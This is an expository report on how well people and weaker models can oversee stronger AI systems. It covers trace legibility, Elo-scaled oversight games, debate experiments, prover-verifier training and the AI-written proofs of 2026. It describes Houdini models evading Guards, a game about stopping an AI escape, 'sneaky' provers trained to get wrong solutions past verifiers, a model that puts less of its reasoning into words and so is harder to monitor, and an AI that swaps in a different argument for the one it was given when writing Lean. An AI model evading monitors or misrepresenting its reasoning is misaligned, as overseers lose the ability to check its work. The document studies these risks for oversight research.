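A reasoning model writes a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces by giving 7,033 problems to 12 open models (models whose weights anyone can download). The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the American law school admission test. They then measured how much each trace helped a weaker reader.

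1. They kept only problems that all the large models had solved.
2. They gave a small model the problem and the beginning of a large model's trace, and let it finish the reasoning and answer.
3. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings, adding three sentences at a time.
4. For each model $T$ they calculated $\mu_T(x)$, the share of problems that the small readers solved after seeing the first $x$ percent of the trace.

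The transfer utility of a model is the average of this share over the whole trace:

$$\mathrm{TU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu_T(x), \qquad X = \{2, 4, \ldots, 100\}.$$

For example, suppose a small reader is right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time after each quarter of one model's trace, and 10%, 10%, 20% and 90% of the time after each quarter of another's. The reader ends at 90% on both traces, but its average accuracy across the four quarters is 60% for the first model and 32.5% for the second.

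A trace that gave the answer in its first sentence would score well without explaining anything. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly the reader's progress was spread over the trace. The main ranking stayed much the same when they cut off every trace before the answer first appeared.

| Model | Accuracy | Trace length (1 = shortest) | Transfer utility (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
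| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report that the most accurate of 12 models ranks 11th for transfer utility. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for trace length. They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but teaches weaker ones little.

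The table supports this conclusion only weakly. The correlation between its two sets of ranks is about −0.17, so the reported −0.39 apparently comes from finer-grained data, such as each model's result in each subject. Without the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI built as a pair, the correlation between the ranks is about +0.27. With so few models, neither rank correlation is distinguishable from zero. Roytburg and colleagues' narrow range for their estimate, −0.42 to −0.36, must reflect the large number of traces, because a dozen models could not give such precision.

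Kimi-K2-Thinking is the clearest exception, ranking third in accuracy and first in transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 comes close behind. Both models write long, repetitive traces, and trace length correlates with transfer utility (0.68) more strongly than accuracy does. The ranking stays similar after correcting for length, so length is only part of the explanation. Length still matters to an overseer, because a trace of 4,700 tokens is roughly 3,500 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read. Even if it leaves out few steps, it could be useless to a manager with ten minutes.

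Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether a trace was correct, which is closer to an overseer's task. In mathematics, the small models did better with traces from models with high transfer utility. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, they scored 0.93 with Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces, some of which contained errors the researchers had planted. With GPT-OSS-120B's traces, they scored 0.83 on planted errors and only 0.47 on the model's own mistakes. In graduate-level science, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They attribute this to the small models lacking facts that nobody can work out from a trace.

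The readers in this study were all models, with between one and seven billion parameters in the main tests, and what a small model lacks may be quite different from what a duty manager lacks. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models because the developers publish only summaries of those models' reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes shorter reasoning than the other leading models compared, leaves out elementary steps, and helps weaker readers less than stronger ones. OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words, which makes the model harder to monitor.

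### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's success depends on the capability gap. In their games, a model called Houdini tries to get past a model called Guard. Each model gets one Elo rating as Houdini and another as Guard, on the scale that chess players use. If the ratings in a game are $E_H$ and $E_G$, the Guard wins with probability

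$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

For general ability $g$, Engels and colleagues used each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again when extra ability no longer helps:

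$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

The slope $\alpha$ is how much skill at the game a model gains for each point of general ability. All three phases appeared in a counting game with a known winning strategy. The researchers then fitted as much of the curve as the data justified to four games that resemble oversight.

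| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | Guards improve faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
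| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 9.4% |

The last column assumes that oversight works in a chain. The Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees a stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. Every round must succeed, so a longer chain makes each round easier but adds another chance to fail. If skill rises equally fast for both sides, the chance that a chain of $n$ rounds succeeds is

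$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n},$$

where $\Delta_g$ is how far the target is ahead of the first Guard in general ability and $\Delta_d$ is how far it is ahead in the game. With $\Delta_g = 500$ and $\Delta_d = 300$, one round succeeds 15% of the time, two rounds 18% and three rounds 16%. These rounds are separate acts of oversight and have nothing to do with inferential steps.

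The estimates fall further as the gap grows, but they are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 points is wider than any the researchers observed. The figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

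Every Houdini in these games also had instructions to defeat the Guard. An agent trying to explain honestly would help its overseer, so the success rates don't measure the duty manager's inferential distance from the agent. The differences between the games are more informative. A wider gap in general ability produced different trends in different tasks, so there is no reason to expect a single curve for all kinds of oversight.

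### Missing facts and missing ability

An overseer may be unable to judge an answer because she lacks information or because she lacks the skill to use it. Debate experiments in 2024 gave quite different results in the two cases.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not see. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Khan and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

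The judges in that experiment had an evidential gap. They could understand the text but had not read it, so a single quotation might settle the question. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested judges who had the same information as the debaters. Debate did not consistently beat letting those judges answer alone, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). *The Oversight Game* (2025) similarly sums up the 2024 findings on weak models judging strong ones as success in some settings and failure when the capability gap is too large. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only if the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, so some gap is necessary for debate to be useful.

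Carro and colleagues added an experiment with 507 non-expert judges. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and neither copy had access to a hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Following Rahman and colleagues (2025), the researchers grouped judges by whether they began with a correct general belief about the development. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a specific claim about American policy on them.

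Before reading a debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the right answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. This gain was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining the answers of several judges, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. In the pooled results, 61% of all judgments were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

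These results show that people can sometimes correct a mistaken belief by reading a debate between models that know far more than they do. The results are weaker evidence on gaps in reasoning, because the judges mostly lacked facts about unfamiliar technologies, which a debater can supply in a sentence, and each debater had only three turns of up to 100 words.

Weaker AI models did not benefit in the same way. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers also told some models to hold a false general belief before they judged. A judge's starting belief affected its accuracy far more than the arguments it read. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. With a true belief, it rose from 91% to 93%.

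A test in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating a lack of ability from a lack of information. A jury of three OpenAI models assessed other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. Each juror had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, so no information was missing. For one of the models under review, the jury's verdicts were exactly right 42% of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models under review, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

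In one case, the jury accepted a model's false claim that certain characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was false because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same character. Two people who had the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, and much better than the jury agreed with either of them. Giving a judge more information therefore doesn't help if the judge cannot use it.

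### Training models to be readable

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether training can make solutions easier to check. They measured readability by giving people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct.

A model was first trained only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. A solution can therefore be unreadable without leaving out steps, although the concise GPT-OSS models might suggest that missing steps are the cause.

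The alternative was a prover-verifier game, which resembles the interactive proofs described earlier but uses trained models on both sides.

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
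3. A new verifier trains on the prover's latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although the only reader in the game was a small model. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

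Readability reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the readable model scored 60% on Kirchner and colleagues' maths problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

Training also depended on the verifier's size, and worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers with unreadable solutions. With equal power, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, developers will need larger verifiers as provers grow, and it is unclear whether people would still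 benefit from training with them.

Kim and Lee removed the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator learns to turn the solver's reasoning into a form that a small verifier can check. The solver scored 57.0% on their test and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained for both goals scored 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which meant it also had to argue for wrong answers, so training penalized it for making those arguments convincing. This penalty can be applied only where the correct answers are already known.

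Both models were built from Llama 2, an old and fairly small system, and the problems were again grade-school maths. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to read. They also note that their single model couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have caused part of its poor result.

The result still suggests that an agent doesn't have to choose between reasoning well and explaining well. The grid agent could reach its conclusion in whatever way works best and then write a separate explanation for the duty manager. Somebody would have to check that explanation, because it could give the same answer without giving the reasons that led the agent to it.

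### Right answers and the number of steps

None of these experiments counts inferential steps. Most record how often a reader or judge is right, which can change while the distance stays the same. A judge who hears a decisive quotation can pick the right answer without following the rest of the argument, so the rise from 60% to 88% in the 2024 experiment doesn't show that judges followed more of the reasoning. Accuracy can also be low when the distance is short. The jury that accepted the false claim about memory was missing one fact, which a programmer could have explained in a sentence.

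Transfer utility comes closest to a count of inferential steps, because it depends on how much of a trace a reader needs before it can finish alone. But that amount is a percentage of each model's own trace, and half of an average trace is about 340 tokens for Gemma-3-12B and about 2,860 for OpenReasoning-32B. A sentence in a trace may also contain several inferential steps or none.

A bigger obstacle is that Roytburg and colleagues compared the models only on problems that all of them had solved. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that every model was explaining the same conclusions, so the study measures differences in how they write. It leaves out the problems that only the strongest models could solve, where the distance would grow if the pessimists are right. The debate experiments also gave every judge questions chosen in advance. Mathematicians reading AI-written proofs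 and grandmasters learning from the chess program AlphaZero are closer to the situation of an overseer whose AI solves problems that weaker models can't.

In the existing data, some capable models leave out steps that weaker readers need, while others of similar accuracy include them. The data don't show that the shortest adequate explanation is getting longer.

Testing whether the gap widens would take one group of people and several generations of models. Each model would first explain the same set of conclusions, and the experimenters would record how long people took before they could answer new questions about them. If stronger models explain better, that time should fall with each generation. Each model would then explain the hardest conclusions it gets right. If the time for those rises, the conclusions are getting harder for people to understand faster than the explanations are improving.

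## AI-written proofs of 2026 and how long experts took to follow them

Between May and November 2026, AI systems produced proofs or counterexamples for several famous open problems in mathematics. Highly skilled specialists tried to follow them without a deadline, and many described publicly how far they got. Their accounts are probably the best record of experts working through reasoning that no person had done before.

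### A proof in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all running on an unreleased model, produced the proof in 88 hours. They could search a stored copy of the internet and run code, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

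The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens along the way. One person reading 230 words a minute without a break would need about 800 years to finish. Mathematicians received a 166-page paper and, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), 616,000 lines of Lean.

Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper doesn't teach us much" and was not written for humans. Gamburd noted shortly after the release that nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages.

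### The idea behind the proof

The equations are

$$\partial_t v + (v\cdot\nabla)v = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta v + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot v = 0,$$

where $v$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ a force from outside. The second equation means that nobody can compress the fluid. OpenAI's agents solved a version of the problem that allows a force, provided it is smooth. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) restates the theorem: for every viscosity there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time 1 while its energy stays bounded.

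A mathematician can choose the flow first and then solve the equation for the force $f$, so it is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed. The hard part is choosing one for which $f$ is smooth, and the proof does this in three stages.

1. It starts with a vortex that spirals inward, shrinks towards a point, and becomes longer and thinner as it speeds up. This flow comes close to balancing the equations by itself.
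2. Smaller corrections to the vortex remove most of the error. What is left is an extremely small remainder and an error that acts like an internal stress in the fluid.
3. Rapid pulses cancel the stress. A pulse that averages to zero can still move momentum on average, because the equations multiply velocities together and the square of a wiggle does not average to zero.

A simplified calculation shows how the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays bounded. If the vortex shrinks to an eighth of its volume and doubles its speed at each stage, its energy halves each time, because energy is proportional to volume times speed squared. If each stage also lasts a quarter as long as the one before, stages of 1, 1/4, 1/16 seconds and so on add up to 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit in that time.

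This outline takes a few minutes to read, but checking that the force really is smooth requires the long calculations in the paper.

### Writing time and reading time

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), which appeared in September, reworks the first two stages of OpenAI's proof and calls the proof a major advance. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which covers the pulses, followed in November. Both parts were therefore complete between 54 and 83 days after OpenAI's release, or roughly 15 to 23 times the 88 hours the agents needed.

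This ratio is rough, because the experts who wrote the exposition probably understood the proof some time before they published, and other specialists may have understood it sooner. The ratio also depends on whether it compares elapsed time or total work. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. A person who spent 40 hours a week on the paper for 12 weeks would have worked 480 hours. Measured in total work, following the proof took far less than finding it.

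Elapsed time is the more useful figure for oversight. A company can add agents to get a proof sooner, but adding readers does little to shorten the time one reader needs to learn something.

Readers seem to have needed less time to follow a second result that OpenAI released the same day. About 100 agents had worked for some 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also break down, in this case with no outside force. By the end of October, two papers had used the approach on the incompressible porous media (IPM) equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) calls the Euler construction its direct precedent. *Finite-time blowup for 2D unforced IPM* (2026) acknowledges that ChatGPT helped its authors understand that construction.

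Applying a method to a new problem is better evidence of understanding than claiming to understand it. The evidence isn't conclusive here, because ChatGPT also helped with some of the calculations in the second paper.

### The code and the paper contain different arguments

Even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, the paper's explanation may not describe that proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) begin *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a faulty proof they gave GPT-6 Astra that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x=0$ the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the theorem passed the check even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

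They then found two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The first concerns an operation that the proof has to undo. To control $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper claims to need $m+4$ derivatives of the input:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

The Lean code has $m+5$ where the paper has $m+4$. Both arguments sum a convergent infinite series over frequencies $k$, with terms that shrink like $1/|k|^3$ in the paper and $1/|k|^4$ in the code. The faster decay requires one more derivative, so the code proves a weaker estimate. Anyone reusing the paper's stronger estimate cannot rely on Lean for it.

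The second mismatch concerns a bound on the pressure, which is a step towards showing that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on one quantity, but the bound in the code also depends on a second and follows from a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem. Nothing in the process rewards keeping the original reasoning, and if that reasoning contains a mistake, the system has to find another argument.

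They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof that readers rely on for an explanation is not the argument in the code that makes the result certain.

Many results lack even this much checking. Aryal reports that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public mathematics repository have Lean versions.

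### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes how prime numbers become rarer along the number line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He released a four-page note and a Lean proof of 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Reading the proof at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

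The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several Lean proof-checkers had accepted every step. Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99%, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he wrote, "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in those parts, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". A few days later he wrote that the code was full of garbage and that he should have cleaned it up first. He expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

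Alpöge directed the work and is an expert in the field, but he still could not explain all of the result, which makes his case an example of inferential distance. Maynard, like the checker in an interactive proof, was nearly certain that the hypothesis was true but did not know why. Mathematicians had already assumed it was true for decades, so the certainty added little, and Maynard said, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

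Mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have published. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book and does not claim to have written it. Calegari wrote that the work on RH could now begin.

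On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of another million-dollar problem. Outsiders could not start working through it because OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

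### What a person still has to check

Lean confirms only that the code in Alpöge's proof proves the statement at the top of the file. A person has to read that statement and decide whether it is the real problem. Understanding AI suggests that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, but that is true only of the steps. When Hindustan Times reported on the proof in late November, nobody outside the team had said that they had checked the statement against the problem.

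For the Riemann Hypothesis, the statement has to be that all zeros of the zeta function, except the known ones at the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly one half. A reader also has to check the definitions it uses. If an error in a definition produced a function with no zeros besides those at the negative even numbers, the theorem would be true but worthless, and every proof-checker would still accept it.

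Checking the statements is much less work than reading the proof. Aryal cites a study by Kallel and El Louadi of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements people had to check were a small fraction of the code.

Even a faithfully stated problem may not be the one experts want solved. Scientific American noted that OpenAI's agents solved the Clay problem as written, but many experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force. The agents' method relies on the force, and it was unclear whether it could work without one. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming breakdown without any force, but they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs.

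The disagreement about the force comes from different premises. The agents took the prize's rules as their goal, while many experts would have added a condition.

### Proof digestion

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, described the problem in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), a few weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He argues that solving a mathematical problem is only the first of several stages. Someone also has to verify the proof, write a clear account of it, and get it through refereeing and publication. The last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, is when the result enters the textbooks. By then mathematicians have given it "its right proof rather than its first proof" and connected it to the rest of the subject.

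Tao calls the stages from exposition onwards "proof digestion". He expects AI systems to speed up the early stages much more than the later ones, so that proofs pile up faster than people can absorb them, which he calls "proof indigestion". His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it, and Alpöge's proof is incomplete by that standard.

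Tao has also published digestions of his own, including one of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found in July using Claude. The conjecture says roughly that if a certain kind of polynomial map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. TagTeam, a feed of blog posts, lists Tao's digestion on 21 July, and *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) dates the discovery to a couple of days earlier.

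Anyone can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but how it could exist still needed explaining. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports Tao's observation that a general map of this size has to satisfy 1,329 equations with only 360 adjustable numbers, so a blind search would almost certainly have missed it. Tao rebuilt the example by multiplying simpler polynomials, which explained most of the coincidences, though one still had no satisfying geometric explanation.

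### Poor writing or new ideas

The 2026 results differ in what readers had to work with.

| Result | Announced | What readers received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distance problem | 20 May | A valid proof | Mathematicians published an improved version the same month |
| Jacobian conjecture | About 19 July | A formula that anyone can check | Tao explained most of it in about two days |
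| Euler equations, no force | 8 September | A paper and Lean code | Other papers had reused the method by the end of October |
| Navier–Stokes equations, with a force | 8 September | 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean | A two-part reworking was complete in November |
| Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | An announcement | Outsiders had nothing to read |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Four pages and 17 million lines of Lean | The author did not yet understand all of it |

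The problems differ in difficulty, so the table cannot show how much of each delay came from the writing. But the mathematicians who read the Navier–Stokes paper blame the writing. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written. Gómez-Serrano complained that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, and thought it could help the field after a serious rewrite.

Tao had described this fault in general terms. Human authors leave signs of difficulty that show readers where to slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. AI systems tend to write easy and hard steps equally smoothly, and often dwell on trivial points while passing quickly over the new ones.

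AI-written proofs can also include too many steps. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI systems tend to rebuild results from foundations where a mathematician would cite a known theorem. An expert who could have understood the citation in seconds then has to read the whole reconstruction. According to *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), Tao has observed that agents write much longer proofs than a person would and rarely find the reorganisation that would make them readable. These proofs are long even though the inferential distance may be short.

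Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI tools to prove a related result about the Euler equations with a force, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call. That is time for about 4,500 words, far fewer than a 166-page paper contains. But this theorem was different and easier, Tao already knew the field well, and the call covered only an outline of the proof. Buckmaster also said that his own paper was rushed and not very well written, so haste may explain part of the problem with OpenAI's paper.

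New ideas caused some of the delay too. The Jacobian counterexample was a formula, so there was no bad writing to get through, but Tao still had to work out why it existed. *Even more on AI and math* gives a researcher's account of reading an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems. The proof seemed well written, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. It read as if its author had pushed through complications where most people would have stopped to look for something simpler. Rewriting the sentences would not fix that, because someone would first have to find the simpler argument.

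In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposes rating a proof by the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct it. This is close to the conditional description length of the proof given what experts know. The measure could separate the two causes of slow reading. If a proof takes months to read but a page of hints would be enough to reconstruct it, the writing is the cause. If no short hint is enough, the proof contains a lot that experts don't know.

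Most of the delay in following the Navier–Stokes proof probably came from how it was written. Specialists already knew many of the concepts, because the strategy built on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed similar breakdowns for simpler equations by hand. It is too early to tell whether the same is true of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, because nobody has yet written a readable version to compare with the code.

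### Why an overseer's position is harder

These readers were some of the best mathematicians in the world, and many of them use AI tools. The duty manager in the grid example is not an expert and has nobody to write her an exposition. She also has only ten minutes, whereas mathematicians can spend two months learning a theorem without the delay doing any harm.

Mathematical proofs can also be checked with unusual precision. According to Hindustan Times, medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to the proof checker Lean. A control room has no equivalent either, because no proof checker can confirm that its readings are accurate or that the neighbouring utility has no power to spare.

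The manager's task is easier in one respect, because she has to decide whether to cut the power but doesn't need to be able to give an expert-level talk on voltage collapse. If engineers had verified a model of the grid in advance, the agent could show her a short statement such as "if load stays above 940 megawatts and the neighbour sends nothing, the voltage will collapse within 20 minutes". She could leave the derivation to the engineers and spend her ten minutes on the two conditions, one of which she could check by phone.

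## Conclusions that need new concepts, not more steps

Boolos's inference becomes short once the listener adds one concept, the inductive set. Other conclusions require her to give up a concept or split one into two. When the duty manager learns tonight's load, she adds a fact of a kind she already understands, whereas a framework change revises the kinds themselves. A prerequisite graph cannot represent such a change because its learning paths only add items.

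### One mass in Newton, two in Einstein

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no neutral vocabulary can express both without losing something. One of his examples is mass, which is always conserved in Newton's mechanics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Kuhn argued that Einstein's equations look like Newton's at low speeds but still refer to Einstein's quantities, so he rejected the common textbook view that Newton's mechanics is just Einstein's at low speeds.

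A collision shows how much this matters. Two lumps of clay, each of 1 kg, meet head-on at 60% of the speed of light and stick together. Relativity multiplies the energy of each moving lump by

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.36}} = 1.25.$$

Rest mass is what someone moving along with an object would measure. Relativistic mass is the rest mass times $\gamma$.

| Quantity | Before | After |
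|---|---|---|
| Newton's mass | 2 kg | 2 kg |
| Sum of rest masses | 2 kg | 2.5 kg |
| Relativistic mass, for someone in the laboratory | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg |
| Relativistic mass, for someone riding on one lump | 3.125 kg | 3.125 kg |

Mass in Newton's theory has three properties. It stays the same through a collision, it is the same for every observer, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. No single quantity in Einstein's theory has all three. The sum of rest masses changes in the collision, and relativistic mass depends on the observer. The rest mass of the two lumps taken as one system is 2.5 kg before and after the collision for every observer, but the rest masses of the separate lumps add up to only 2 kg. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" had referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass.

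A Newtonian who hears that the final lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kg will assume that someone added half a kilogram of clay. The statement is true, but further measurement won't help him understand it. He has to distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass and drop the assumption that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.

Critics objected that if the meanings had changed, the two theories could not contradict each other, and no experiment could favour either. In later essays Kuhn narrowed the claim to small clusters of terms that depend on one another. Only these resist translation, he wrote, and a person can still learn the other theory from within, as people learn a second language without translating it into their first. An overseer may likewise be able to learn a concept that the agent cannot paraphrase for her, but she has to learn it by using it, which takes longer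 than hearing a definition.

### Heat and current as stuff

The psychologist Micheline Chi theorises that some mistakes survive years of good teaching because people assign a new thing to the wrong broad category and assume that it behaves like the other things in it. Students tend to think of heat and electric current as substances, so they expect a bulb to use up some of the current and leave less for the next bulb in the loop. But the current is the same all the way round, and the bulb takes energy from it. Chi classes current as an emergent process, a large-scale pattern that arises when many particles interact at once. A student who thinks of current as a substance can memorise any number of facts about it and still interpret each one as a fact about a substance.

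Picturing electricity as a substance helps the manager understand line limits, because a line is rather like a pipe that can carry only so much. The picture fails when the agent tells her that the grid is short of reactive power. She will look for a spare supply and assume that any will do. But reactive power travels poorly over long, heavily loaded lines, so a surplus at a distant plant may be useless. The picture fits voltage collapse even less, because nothing runs out.

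James Slotta and Chi tested the theory in *Helping Students Understand Challenging Topics in Science Through Ontology Training* (2006). One group of students first worked through a computer lesson on emergent processes, while a control group did a task unrelated to categories. Both groups then studied the same text on electricity. The students who had taken the lesson explained current better and did better on qualitative problems.

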